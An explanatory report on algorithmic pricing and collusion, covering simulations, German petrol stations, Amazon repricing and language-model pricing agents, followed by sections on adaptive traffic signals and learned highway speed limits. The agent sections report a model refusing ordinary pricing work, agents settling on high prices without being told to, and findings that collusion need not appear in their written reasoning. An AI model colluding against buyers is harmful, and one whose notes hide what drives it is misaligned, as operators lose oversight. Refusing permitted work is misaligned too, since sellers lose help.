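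One of the seven was UCB, short for "upper confidence bound". Of the 21 markets without it, 20 ended up at competitive prices, within a step or so of cost. The exception paired PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, with a program that predicts its rival's next price from recent ones. Of the seven markets with UCB, five became competitive. When two UCB programs competed with each other, prices stayed at 0.93 on a scale from cost (0) to the highest allowed price (1).

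The competitive results must be due partly to the learning method, and not only to a market where buyers all choose the cheaper seller and undercutting is very profitable. When Calvano and colleagues made their products identical, Q-learning still kept the collusion index above 0.77. Three of the seven programs, including UCB, learn only from their own profits and ignore the rival's last price. They resemble the Q-learning programs without memory, which also priced close to the competitive level. PPO, however, does aim for long-run profit, and it still ended up at competitive prices in five of its seven markets, so aiming for future profit is evidently not enough to produce collusion.

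The round robin shows that high prices are not a general result of letting programs learn. It doesn't refute the earlier simulations, because Q-learning was not one of the seven programs and each program ran with only one group of settings. We also can't infer from the 20 out of 21 result how often real markets will be competitive, because Bichler and colleagues chose the programs and firms might choose others.

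Prices were also slow to become competitive in markets where no program used the rival's price to work out what every other price it could have charged would have earned. These markets took a median of 600,000 rounds, and some took several million, so customers there would have waited years for the competitive price. When programs that did make this calculation faced each other, their prices became competitive within 10,000 rounds.

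### High prices without punishment

Two UCB programs are very unlikely to be colluding as economists define it, because without using the other's price, neither can learn a rule for responding to a price cut. Their high prices probably come from poor exploration.

UCB adds a bonus to each price's average profit so far, with larger bonuses for prices it has rarely tried, and charges the price with the highest total. Because it does not choose at random, two copies with similar records will tend to try the same prices at the same time. Suppose there are 100 buyers and no costs. When both copies charge $10, each earns $500, and when both charge $9, each earns $450. A copy that charged $9 while the other charged $10 would earn $900, but if their trials keep coinciding, this will happen too rarely to raise the average profit for $9 above that for $10, so both copies will favor $10. Bichler and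 colleagues do not test this explanation directly, but it is consistent with UCB reaching high prices against its own copy and competitive prices against most other programs.

Other researchers have raised the same doubt about learning programs in general. Marty and Warin (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, cite work by Abada and colleagues that links high prices to programs exploring less and increasingly repeating what has worked. Calvano and colleagues themselves point to a 2008 simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learning programs chose how much to produce. Programs with no memory and no concern for the future still restricted output, and did so more than programs that had both. Programs without memory cannot retaliate, so their lower output may instead come from a failure to learn.

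For the Q-learning programs in the pricing simulations, poor exploration is a much weaker explanation. Their profits tended to be highest when they explored a lot and learned slowly, although exploring too much or learning too slowly eventually reduced profits. Sessions with harsher punishments also tended to have higher profits (a correlation of 0.76). In about half the sessions of the main experiment, each program had found the best possible reply to the other, and on average the programs missed only 0.2 percent of the profit available to them. They did worse in rare situations, where they had less experience, but even there the average loss was under 2 percent.

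The high prices that two UCB programs set are therefore less likely to last, since either seller could earn more by switching to a program that undercuts the other.

### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where petrol stations' prices are public and pricing software became widely available in 2017. According to Harrington (2024), many stations adopted software supplied by a2i Systems. Its developers reveal little about how it works, but they advertise that it learns from past prices, sales and costs, and that most customers let it run without human intervention.

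In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) measured changes in stations' margins, the gap between the price of fuel and its cost. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarise the methods and main figures in an article with the same title.

No public record showed which stations had adopted the software, so the researchers inferred it from changes in pricing behaviour. For each station, they tracked how often it changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to rivals' changes, and how strongly it responded to oil prices and to local weather. For each of these four measures, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most clearly. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the four changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017,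 around the time suppliers were advertising the software. The timing makes the method credible, but some stations must have changed their behaviour for other reasons, and the method may have missed adopters whose pricing barely changed.

Stations that adopt pricing software may also differ from those that don't. A station that expects a good year might be more willing to pay for the software, and its margins would have risen anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore used an instrument, something that makes adoption more likely but should not affect margins in any other way. Their instrument was the share of a brand's stations that had adopted, because a brand's headquarters may subsidise new technology for all its stations, whatever the prospects of any one of them. But headquarters may change other things at the same time, such as its general pricing policy, and the estimated effect of the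 software would then include the effect of those changes.

With this method, adoption raised margins by roughly 15 percent on average. The increase was not the same everywhere:

| Local market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No increase |
| Two or three stations, some adopt | No increase |
| Two or three stations, all adopt | Almost 40 percent higher than where none adopt |

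These are increases in margins, so pump prices rise by a much smaller percentage. If a station makes 10 cents on a litre, a 40 percent increase adds 4 cents, or €2 on a 50-litre tank.

Stations with no local rival did not benefit from the software, and neither did stations in small markets that adopted it alone. Both should have gained if the software only forecast demand better, so the extra margin seems to come from the interaction between stations that all use such software.

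Where all the stations in a market had adopted algorithmic pricing, they also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own prices, but not more likely to follow a rival's increase. Fast matching removes most of the reward for a cut, because a station that is cheapest for only five minutes wins hardly any customers. Clark and Ershov compare this behaviour to the punishment strategies in theories of collusion. It could also be a simple price-matching rule, though, and researchers could not force a German station to cut its price and watch what followed, as Calvano and colleagues did with their programs.

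The study also doesn't show whether neighbouring stations used the same software. If they did, the higher margins might come from a common pricing algorithm, as the Justice Department alleged of RealPage, rather than from separate programs that learned to keep prices high. Clark and Ershov therefore call for competition authorities to carry out a census of the software petrol stations use. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any brand or software supplier. The study makes a good case that the software weakened competition, but it doesn't establish how.

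### Price wars and resets on Amazon

On Amazon, automated pricing at first made goods cheaper. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, a study by the economist Leon Musolff, compares prices before and after sellers began to use repricing tools, which change prices automatically. Sellers who adopted one lowered their prices by 16.93 percent, and market prices fell by 9.67 percent.

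Constant undercutting is bad for sellers, so the companies that supply the tools introduced what the study calls resetting strategies, which regularly raise the price to try to get competitors to follow. Suppose two sellers have undercut each other down to $15 for a phone case, and one resets to $20 overnight. If the other's tool always charges one cent less than the cheapest rival, its price jumps to $19.99. The undercutting then starts again from a higher level, and the next reset comes before the price has fallen very far. The study finds that resets do raise competitors' prices.

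Resetting needs no learning or punishment, unlike the strategies in the simulations. Someone deliberately writes a rule that raises prices, and it works without communication between sellers because the other sellers' rules are predictable. Resetting seems a more immediate risk than Q-learning because it needs only simple software and takes effect within a day.

Programs that learn to coordinate do not necessarily make buyers worse off. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) studies sellers whose programs set both prices and advertising bids. In its data, heavier use of algorithms was associated with lower prices than otherwise predicted where shoppers found it hard to search. If programs learn not to outbid each other for adverts, sellers' costs fall at the expense of the platform that sells the adverts, and sellers can pass some of the saving on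 to buyers.

### Project Nessie

Amazon also sells products itself, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, accuses it of using other shops' automatic reactions to raise prices. The FTC alleges that a secret algorithm, code-named Project Nessie, predicted which products other online stores would also raise prices on if Amazon did. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Fails to Secure Early Victory in California Antitrust Case*, the FTC estimates that this cost Americans more than a billion dollars.

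Amazon says that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" the tool and that the company stopped using it several years ago. It says the tool was meant to stop its price matching from producing unsustainably low prices. The two accounts may partly describe the same behaviour, since a program ends a downward price spiral by raising a price or declining to match one. If so, the dispute is about which products the tool selected and how far it raised their prices, which only Amazon's internal records can settle.

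If the FTC is right, Nessie resembles the resetting tools but also forecasts where a reset would work. Other stores would not have needed to know that it existed, because a store that automatically matches Amazon's price follows it up as well as down.

The FTC and a group of states sued Amazon in 2023, and a federal judge in Seattle let the core claims proceed in 2024 (IBTimes UK, *Shopping Elsewhere Will Not Save You*). The case covers much more than Nessie, including claims that Amazon punished sellers who offered lower prices elsewhere. The trial, which will have no jury, was due to begin in late March 2027 (Koenig, 2026, *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*). On 9 October 2026 the judge refused to delay it (Koenig, 2026, *Amazon Can't Push Back FTC Antitrust Trial*).

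A week later Amazon asked the judge to remove the Nessie claims from the case (Riley, 2026, *Amazon Seeks To Nix 'Project Nessie' Claims From FTC Suit*). The two sides were still arguing over the scope of the trial in late November. On 4 December their economists disagreed before the judge about the effects of Amazon's pricing policies (Riley, 2026, *Amazon Hearing Spotlights Economics Of FTC's Antitrust Suit*). The billion-dollar figure is still an allegation by the FTC.

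## What happens when language models set prices?

A language model can set prices without first training on the market, and the need for that training is the main practical obstacle to using Q-learning. In the same simulated market, pairs of language models have settled on high prices in about 200 rounds, compared with 850,000 for Q-learning. If prices change daily, 200 rounds is under seven months. The seller can write the instructions in a few sentences of ordinary English, without any mathematics.

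### From prompt to price

Fish and colleagues built a pricing agent that other researchers have since copied. In each round, a small program sends the model a prompt, which contains:

- the seller's goal, such as maximising long-run profit
- the cost of one unit, and a price above which nobody will buy
- the last 100 rounds, with the seller's own price, sales and profit and the rival's price
- two files of notes, one for plans and one for insights, which the model wrote in the previous round

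The model replies with its observations, new text for both files, and a price. It keeps nothing else between rounds. In a market with a single seller, agents that kept their notes in these files found the monopoly price in 12 of 12 runs, compared with 6 of 12 when the researchers erased the notes after every round.

Nobody tells the model the demand formula or whether its rival is a person or a program. It can communicate with the rival only through its price.

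### Small changes in wording

Fish and colleagues first tested five models as single sellers, because a model that can't price well alone is unlikely to do so against a rival. Only GPT-4, in its June 2023 version, found the monopoly price in all three runs. (Claude 2.1 refused to go on in two of its three runs, in one case because its advice might "take advantage of consumers".)

They then had two GPT-4 agents compete in the duopoly that Calvano and colleagues had used, for 300 rounds at a time. Each agent's top priority was to maximise the seller's long-run profit. A cautious prompt added that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability". An undercutting prompt encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that charging less than the competitor usually increases sales. Neither prompt mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars.

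Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level in their 21 runs. With the undercutting prompt, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, about halfway between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. The sellers' profits correspond to a collusion index of 0.55. With the cautious prompt, prices were significantly higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the monopoly level. When the researchers asked agents with the cautious prompt whether a lower price would typically sell more, the agents answered yes 20 times out of 20, so the undercutting prompt did not work by giving the model new information.

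When one agent had the cautious prompt and the other had the undercutting prompt, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the agent with the undercutting prompt charged less than the other and earned more. Choosing a prompt is therefore like choosing a price in the two-seller market. The sellers earn the most combined profit if both use the cautious prompt, but each can earn more by switching to the undercutting one.

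In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the cautious prompt. Prices averaged 1.79, which is 70 percent of the way to the monopoly price, but the collusion index was only 0.43. If both sellers had charged a steady 1.79, the index would have been almost 0.9, so in some runs the two prices must have been very unequal or high enough to drive buyers away. GPT-5.2 still overcharged buyers, but it profited less from high prices than GPT-4 did.

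### Planting a sentence about price wars

The agents may have kept prices high to avoid price wars. Of the 239 sentences in the GPT-4 agents' plans that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. But those 239 were a tiny share of the 88,419 sentences in the plans, and the reasons a model writes down may not determine the price it sets.

Fish and colleagues therefore tested whether such sentences change prices. They returned to early rounds of finished runs, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights, and asked for a new price. Over 3,024 trials, prices were 0.039 higher on average than in the original runs. When they planted sentences about undercutting instead, prices were 0.038 lower. Erasing the insights can't explain why prices rose in one case and fell in the other, so this is good evidence that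 the content of the plans affects prices.

The increase of 0.039 is small, though, at less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The trials also covered only rounds 2 to 13, so they don't show why prices were still high 250 rounds later. An operator can't rule out high prices by reading an agent's notes either, because recent research cited by Bichler and colleagues found that collusive outcomes need not show up in a model's written reasoning.

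The evidence that agents punish price cuts is weaker. When a rival charged 10 cents less, agents with the cautious prompt charged about 1 cent less in the next round, and agents with the undercutting prompt about 0.2 cents less. By the demand formula, a seller that cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 for one round would gain about 0.07 and then lose less than 0.03 from the cautious agent's response, so the punishment would not deter the cut. Agents might react more strongly to a large cut, but Fish and colleagues did not force one, whereas Calvano and colleagues did with their programs. The high prices may therefore depend more on agents' reluctance to cut than on retaliation. They count as collusion under the broad definition that Fish and colleagues use, but it is unclear whether they meet the narrower one.

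### The same model and prompt at different prices

Besides wording the prompt, a seller who deploys a model decides how to present past sales, whether to include the rival's prices, what form the answer should take and how often to ask for one. Bichler and colleagues rebuilt the agent with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the cautious wording, then changed these other choices while keeping the model and the goal the same.

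In some versions, a summary replaced the round-by-round history, with one line for each price the agent had charged and the average sales and profit at that price. In others, the model gave a probability for each of 21 prices instead of naming one price, and ordinary software drew the actual prices at random from that distribution. This can save money, because one answer can cover many rounds.

The table shows where average prices ended up on a scale from the competitive price (0) to the monopoly price (1), with five runs per version. This scale measures prices, unlike the collusion index, which measures profits.

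| What the agent receives and returns | Price level |
|---|---|
| Raw history with rival's prices; one price each round | 0.97 |
| Same, but returns a price distribution | 1.07 |
| Same as the first, but without rival's prices | 0.56 |
| Same as the first, but with a summary | 0.53 |
| Summary without rival's prices; one price each round | 0.31 |
| Summary without rival's prices; a price distribution each round | 0.24 |
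| Summary without rival's prices; a price distribution every 50 rounds | 0.14 |

Prices fell mainly when the agent received different information. Summaries lowered prices in every run, while hiding the rival's prices had very uneven effects, with runs ranging from about 0.25 to 0.93. Returning a price distribution did not lower prices by itself, and neither did giving the agent less history. Agents that received only the last five rounds in raw form still charged about the monopoly price.

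The agents' notes changed along with the prices. When agents saw raw histories and rival prices, 98 percent of their notes discussed concerns such as the rival's likely response or the risk of a price war. When they saw summaries without rival prices and returned a distribution, 3 percent did, and the agents mostly wrote about which of their own prices had worked. Like the Q-learning programs without memory, an agent that knows only its own results has little basis for expecting that a price cut today will lead its rival to charge less tomorrow.

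The change raised buyers' surplus, the value they get from their purchases beyond what they pay, from 33.7 per round in the first version to 66.1 in the last. At the competitive price, it would have been 71.5. In a market where all buyers went to the cheaper seller, the share of the available surplus that buyers kept also rose, from 15 percent when both agents had raw histories to 95 percent when both worked from summaries and returned distributions.

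Inspecting only the model and its stated goal would have revealed no difference between the versions at 0.97 and 0.14. Asking the model doesn't help much either. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 in ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, the answer was no.

The result also depends on the rival, so even a complete description of one seller's agent would not settle the question. In the two-seller market, the raw-history agent averaged 1.11 on the same scale against a copy of itself, but 0.04 against a learning program that used its rival's price to work out what every other price would have earned. These averages come from only three and five runs, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

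### When the sellers differ

Most of these experiments pair identical agents, but real competitors may use different ones. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters, using a 32-billion-parameter version of the open-source model DeepSeek-R1 (parameters are the values a model learns in training). They ran each combination of agents ten times in the same logit market. A run ended when prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

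They began with a theory of when a seller will resist undercutting. Suppose that a detected price cut ends cooperation for good. A seller will then keep its price high only if its discount factor is at least

$$\bar\delta = \frac{\pi^D-\pi^C}{\pi^D-\pi^C+\rho\,(\pi^C-\pi^N)}$$

where $\pi^D$ is the profit from undercutting, $\pi^C$ the profit from cooperating, $\pi^N$ the competitive profit, and $\rho$ the chance that the rival detects the cut. With the two-seller profits given earlier (0.41, 0.337 and 0.223), the threshold is about 0.39 if the rival always notices and 0.76 if it notices one cut in five. Sellers should therefore find high prices harder to sustain if one of them cares little about the future or cannot see the other's prices.

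The experimental results matched both predictions in direction. In the table, "patient" means that an agent's prompt gives a discount factor of 0.95. All agents are patient unless stated otherwise.

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 1.47 | +22% |
| One patient agent, one that ignores the future | 1.62 | 1.47 | +10% |
| Two that ignore the future | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0% |
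| Two agents, only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 1.47 | +7% |
| One agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 | 1.47 | +8% |
| One agent, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 1.47 | +2% |
| One 32-billion and one 14-billion-parameter agent | 1.78 | 1.47 | +21% |
| Three agents | 2.00 | 1.37 | +46% |
| Four agents | 1.63 | 1.33 | +23% |
| Five agents | 1.51 | 1.31 | +15% |

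The theory predicts price levels less well. A seller that ignores the future should undercut until prices are competitive, but the mixed pair's prices stayed 10 percent above that level. When one agent could not see past prices, prices were lower than the theory suggests, falling more than two thirds of the way to the competitive level. That agent could still infer a price cut from its own lost sales, and at a discount factor of 0.95 the theory allows cooperation at the monopoly price as long as the agent notices more than about one cut in thirty.

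The figures here for three or more sellers differ from the paper's because they compare prices with the competitive price for each number of sellers, calculated from the demand formula. Keppo and colleagues measure every price against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and report increases of 36, 11 and 3 percent for three, four and five agents. But the competitive price falls as more sellers join, and even five agents charged 15 percent more than the competitive price for five sellers. That may be an underestimate, because the five agents never converged and the price shown is the lowest one in the final round. Three agents averaged 2.00, which is exactly the monopoly price for three sellers. Adding competitors seems to weaken coordination from four sellers on, but less than a reader would conclude from the paper's percentages.

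The low prices against Q-learning are also hard to generalise. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed tens of thousands of rounds to adapt to a new partner, so 1,000 rounds show only how the two types interact at first. Not every difference between sellers protects buyers. When a larger model was paired with a smaller one, the larger set a high price and the smaller followed, although they took 458 rounds on average to converge, compared with 195 for two equal models.

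Bichler and colleagues found a less stable kind of leadership when one agent received raw histories and the other received only summaries that left out its rival's prices. The products were identical, with a cost of 0.10 and a highest possible price of 0.36. The agent with raw histories repeatedly returned to 0.36. The other learned from its own sales that it could sell just below that price, and it took 71 percent of the profit late in the run. Buyers paid an average of 0.26 in the last 100 rounds, so limiting one seller's information did not make this market competitive. When both agents could see each other's prices, the average was 0.356. Markets that used a different model, GPT-5.6 Terra, ended with prices between 0.29 and 0.36. Each of these results comes from a single run, so they show what can happen but not how often.

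Firms might also adopt language models because the models are good at undercutting competitors. When agents that worked from summaries competed with four conventional learning programs, the agents earned 71 to 72 percent of the profit over 2,000 rounds, mostly by charging less than programs that were still learning. Buyers may benefit when the first firm adopts such an agent, but lose out later if its competitors adopt agents that keep prices high.

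### Attempts to prevent high prices

Instructions can lower prices, but not reliably. Fish and colleagues changed the undercutting prompt to say that earlier profit is always better than later profit, which should make a price cut more attractive. The average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. The researchers speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the model write more about it.

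Keppo and colleagues got competitive prices from two agents by setting the discount factor in the agents' prompts to zero, which tells them to ignore future profits. Few firms would want to give that instruction, which is much stronger than a preference for early profit. They also found that a different model, GPT-5-mini, responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. An honest seller could use such an instruction, but it doesn't protect against a seller who leaves it out.

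Changing the information that agents receive had larger effects. Bichler and colleagues suggest that online marketplaces could give pricing agents delayed or summarised data instead of each rival's full price history. But where prices are public, sellers could avoid this restriction by collecting the prices themselves. Summaries lowered prices even when the agent could see its rival's price, so the marketplace would also have to control the format of the data inside the seller's own system.

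### Use in real markets

Companies have begun to use generative AI for pricing, but no one has yet shown that language models lead to prices above the competitive level in a real market. Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, among the adopters. Anthropic let its model Claude set prices in a small shop, and in September 2026 released a blueprint for merchant agents that can prepare price changes for a person to approve. Keppo and colleagues considered such uses too recent for large-scale public data to exist.

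Fish and colleagues also cite Adams and others, who found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. That research covers AI pricing in general, and firms with growing markups may be more likely to invest in it. The German petrol stations discussed earlier adopted their software before language models were available to set prices.

The simulations also leave out much of what real sellers deal with, including stock, many products, and customers who search for better offers. These could make coordination harder. But the simulated agents could communicate only through prices, and real agents may have other channels. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models that had other ways to communicate used them to collude.

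## How do automated signals and speed limits decide who waits?

Engineers design neighbouring traffic signals to share information and work together, as drivers want. But a green light for one street means a red light for the street that crosses it, and giving cars more time often makes pedestrians wait longer. Older signals divide the time using a timetable that an engineer wrote in advance. Newer ones use live data, so the reason for a red light may be a street or two away, where the person waiting can't see it.

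### From timetables to live schedules

Fixed-time signals follow plans that engineers base on past traffic counts, often with different plans for different hours and days. Actuated signals add detectors and simple rules, such as extending a green while cars keep arriving. Adaptive signals adjust their timing continuously. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026) names SCATS and SCOOT as widely used adaptive systems. Both use detector data and a model of traffic flow to adjust the cycle length, the offsets between junctions, and the share of the cycle that each phase gets (the split). Most American signals still ran on timers in 2022, according to *The future of open city streets could start with smarter traffic lights* (Simek, 2022).

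Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh built Surtrac, an adaptive system in which a computer at each junction works out its own signal schedule. The computer detects approaching vehicles through a traffic camera, groups them into platoons and schedules each platoon as one job. It revises the schedule every second. Once a platoon has crossed, the computer sends the number, speed and direction of the cars to the computers at junctions downstream, so they can schedule for the cars before they arrive.

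After the researchers installed Surtrac at nine junctions in 2012, travel times fell by 26 percent and time spent idling at red lights fell by 40 percent. But pedestrians and cyclists noticed that they were waiting longer. Simek attributes this to the cameras, which pointed at vehicles. A scheduler can reduce only the delays it has data on, so the schedule did not account for people outside the cameras' view. The developers say their method could schedule pedestrians too, but that data on them is hard to collect because they stop and change direction more than cars do.

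### A red light for the longer queue

Max pressure, a rule that traffic researchers often study, chooses each green from queue lengths. For each street, it subtracts the queue at the next light ($q_{\text{ahead}}$) from the queue at this one ($q_{\text{here}}$), then multiplies the difference by the discharge rate $s$, the number of cars per minute that can cross on green:

$$\text{score} = s\,(q_{\text{here}} - q_{\text{ahead}})$$

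The street with the highest score gets the green light. Suppose 12 cars are waiting to go north-south, and the street they would enter already has a queue of 10. Another 8 cars are waiting to go east-west, towards a queue of 1. If the discharge rates are equal, we can ignore them, and the scores are 12 − 10 = 2 for north-south and 8 − 1 = 7 for east-west. The east-west cars get the green light, even though fewer of them are waiting.

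This makes sense for the network because the east-west cars have room to move, while the north-south cars would only join another long queue and could block the junction if that street filled up. But the driver at the front of the north-south queue only sees 8 cars go ahead of 12. Knowing the rule, which fits on one line, would not help this driver much without the count of cars on the next street.

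The driver may not wait long. If five east-west cars cross and nothing else changes, 3 cars remain on that street with a queue of 6 ahead of them. The street's score drops to −3, and north-south gets the next green. But if the queue ahead of the north-south cars grows to 12, their score is 0, and they could wait through several more east-west greens. Their delay then depends partly on the next junction's signal, which calculates its own scores from its own queues, so the full reason for the wait isn't in either signal's program.

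The rule also leaves out how long anyone has waited. A single car with an empty street ahead scores 1 whether it has waited ten seconds or five minutes, unless engineers add a maximum wait. Pedestrians do not appear in the formula.

Some signals follow a rule that drivers can work out. In Albuquerque and Portland, Oregon, officials have set some signals to stay red until a vehicle approaches and to turn green much earlier for drivers within the speed limit. An Albuquerque official quoted in *Some US cities have begun rewarding careful drivers with fewer red lights* (McMurray, 2026) says drivers learn "pretty quickly" that speeding means stopping. Portland's signals manager says average speed at the first junction tested fell from 39 mph to 30, the speed limit. These signals depend on drivers understanding them, because a driver who didn't connect the red light with speeding would have no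 reason to slow down.

### Boston's engineers and Google's recommendations

Google's Green Light recommends small changes to existing signal plans, and city engineers decide whether to make them. In the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*, Jascha Franklin-Hodge, Boston's former Chief of Streets, describes how the city has used Green Light since 2024.

Green Light uses anonymised data on the movement of phones. It infers a junction's phases from when traffic stops and moves, then looks for changes that would reduce delay. It might recommend moving five seconds from one phase to another, or shifting the offset between two neighbouring signals. It isn't connected to the signals, so an engineer reads the recommendation on a dashboard, decides whether to accept it and, if so, changes the plan. The changes can be tiny. Axios' *One fix for Boston traffic jams?* (2025)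 reports that the city lengthened the green by seven seconds at one signal and by three at another nearby.

The engineers catch errors when Green Light infers the phases wrongly, which sometimes happens, especially at complicated junctions. They also catch cases where it doesn't account for some of the people affected. For example, Franklin-Hodge says a longer cycle at a busy junction near a train station might help cars but would make pedestrians wait longer.

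Longer signal cycles lose less time to phase changes but make pedestrians wait longer. Suppose that changing between phases wastes 10 seconds in every cycle, and that pedestrians can start crossing during only 10 seconds of it. With a 90-second cycle, the changes waste 11 percent of the time, and a pedestrian who arrives at a random moment waits 36 seconds on average. With a 120-second cycle, the changes waste 8 percent, but the average wait rises to 50 seconds. Franklin-Hodge argues that a smarter AI could not solve this trade-off, because the right balance depends on what the city values. Boston has settled part of it in advance by giving a 45-foot crosswalk at least 20 seconds of crossing time, however heavy the traffic.

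By his account, Boston has followed recommendations at more than a quarter of its 900 signalised junctions. Delay fell by 13 percent on average at the modified junctions. The city reversed the changes at about a third of locations because they didn't help or made things worse. He doesn't say whether the 13 percent includes those locations. If it doesn't, and delay there returned to its old level, the average reduction across all the junctions the city changed would be less than 9 percent.

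Other published figures are similar. A city official told Axios in July 2025 that the average reduction was 13.5 percent across 114 junctions, and the City of Boston reports that delay fell by 21 and 24 percent at two named junctions. But all these figures come from current or former city officials, and Boston relies on Green Light to measure the effects of Green Light's own recommendations. There seems to be no independent evaluation. Such a study would need to compare the modified junctions with similar ones left alone, because some junctions that looked bad when Google examined them would have improved anyway. It would also need to separate the effects of better timing from those of repairs, since some recommendations turned out to stem from broken detectors or wrongly configured signal plans.

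Green Light can coordinate neighbouring signals but does not analyse a whole corridor or network. Franklin-Hodge warns that a change that helps one junction could push the queue to another with less space for it. Max pressure tries to avoid this problem by subtracting the queue ahead. Engineers had approved all of the changes that the city later reversed, and the high share of reversals suggests that checking each change after it takes effect matters as much as approving it beforehand.

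Green Light has spread well beyond Boston and was in 18 cities, according to Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025). Veja's *Google leva IA aos semáforos de São Paulo para tentar reduzir trânsito* reports that it has since reached São Paulo, which has about 6,000 signalised junctions and where city engineers again decide which changes to apply.

Outside researchers have studied signal upgrades in Tennessee, though not Green Light. In *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, Gu and Han (2025) compared crashes before and after the state improved signals and their timing in four cities. Rear-end crashes fell significantly in three of them, including Nashville, where they dropped from 8.0 to 6.3 per junction per year. But the later period was 2021 and 2022, when the pandemic had changed how people travelled. The researchers also could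 not get the timing plans for individual signals, so they could measure the upgrade's average results but not determine which timing changes had produced them.

### Signals that learn

Reinforcement learning could in principle replace an engineer's timing plan. Chen, Fang and Sadeh wrote in *The Real Deal* (2022) that they knew of no city that had used reinforcement learning to control signals. They identified interpretability as one obstacle, because authorities need to audit and adjust a plan before they can trust it. In 2026, Kwesiga and colleagues still considered the method unready for real streets.

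Kwesiga and colleagues trained a program on a simulated four-way junction, where it reduced average delay by 11 to 32 percent compared with well-tuned actuated signals. A program trained on one pattern of trips performed worse when the pattern changed substantially, but training on varied patterns largely solved this.

The reward determines whose waiting time the program reduces. In this experiment, the reward at each step was

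$$r = -\sum_{v} \frac{d_v}{d_{\max}}$$

where $d_v$ is the delay of vehicle $v$ and $d_{\max}$ is a constant, 300 seconds. A bus with fifty passengers counts the same as a car with one, and pedestrians don't count. San Jose has made a different choice with software that holds a green or shortens a red for an approaching bus. The city says this has made its bus routes 20 percent faster, according to Fast Company's *San Jose just made its buses 20% faster*. Drivers on the cross street may wait a few seconds longer as a result.

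### Sixty-seven signs on Interstate 24

A learned program sets speed limits on a 17-mile stretch of Interstate 24 (I-24), a public highway near Nashville that carries about 160,000 vehicles a day. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built the system and describe it in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit*. Overhead signs about half a mile apart show a lower limit when traffic ahead is slow, so that drivers don't reach the back of a queue at full speed. The signs went live in June 2023 with a rule-based program, which the learned program replaced on 8 March 2024.

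Each of the 67 signs has its own controller, but all of them use the same learned policy, meaning the same function from inputs to speed limits. Every 30 seconds, a controller receives:

- traffic speed and occupancy from its own radar sensor, usually a little way past the sign (occupancy indicates how densely vehicles fill the road)
- the same two measurements from the sensor for the next sign upstream, the one that drivers pass first
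- the limit that the next sign downstream is about to show

The policy then sets a speed limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. The controllers set their limits in order, starting with the sign farthest downstream. They receive no measurements from distant parts of the road, so information about a queue two miles ahead reaches a controller only through the limits set for the signs in between.

The reward in training had three parts:

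$$r = w_a r_a + w_s r_s + w_m r_m$$

The adaptability term $r_a$ penalises a high limit in congested traffic. The safety term $r_s$ rewards limits that step down smoothly before a queue, and the mobility term $r_m$ rewards a high limit when traffic allows one. People chose the weights $w$, which set the trade-off between caution and speed, before the program began to learn.

Zhang and colleagues trained eight controllers in a simulation of seven miles of the highway, where a busy on-ramp caused congestion. They assumed that only 5 percent of drivers would obey the signs. Every controller uses the same policy and mostly local data, so the researchers could then copy the policy to many more signs, first in a longer simulation and then on the highway itself.

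### Masks and guards

The 67 controllers make about 193,000 decisions a day, far too many for engineers to approve one by one, the way engineers in Boston do. The designers instead restricted what the signs could show.

The national manual on traffic signs allows limits to step down by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next. The software enforces this with a mask, a filter that removes forbidden choices before the policy picks one. If the next sign downstream is about to show 40, this one may show at most 50, so the mask removes 60 and 70. Suppose the policy had given 60 mph a probability of 50 percent, 50 mph 30 percent, 40 mph 15 percent and 30 mph 5 percent. With 60 gone, the others double to 60, 30 and 10 percent, and the sign will most likely show 50. (These probabilities are invented.)

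The same restriction on step-downs gives drivers advance warning. If one sign shows 30, the sign before it can show at most 40, the one before that 50, and the one before that 60. Drivers therefore meet the first reduced limit at least a mile and a half before the sign that shows 30, perhaps on a clear road. Like the north-south driver at the junction, they would need information from farther ahead to understand why the limit is lower.

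Three guards then check the policy's choice:

- **Speed matching.** If the policy picks 30, or picks 70 in dense traffic, the guard uses the actual traffic speed rounded up to the next ten. For example, if the policy picks 30 while traffic moves at 43 mph and the next sign shows 60, this sign will show 50.
- **Local maximum.** A sign on a stretch with a maximum of 55 or 65 mph never shows more than that. Operators can also lower the maximum, for instance during roadworks.
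- **Bounce correction.** A single sign can't show a higher limit than both its neighbours. If drivers would meet 30, 60 and 50, the guard changes the 60 to 50.

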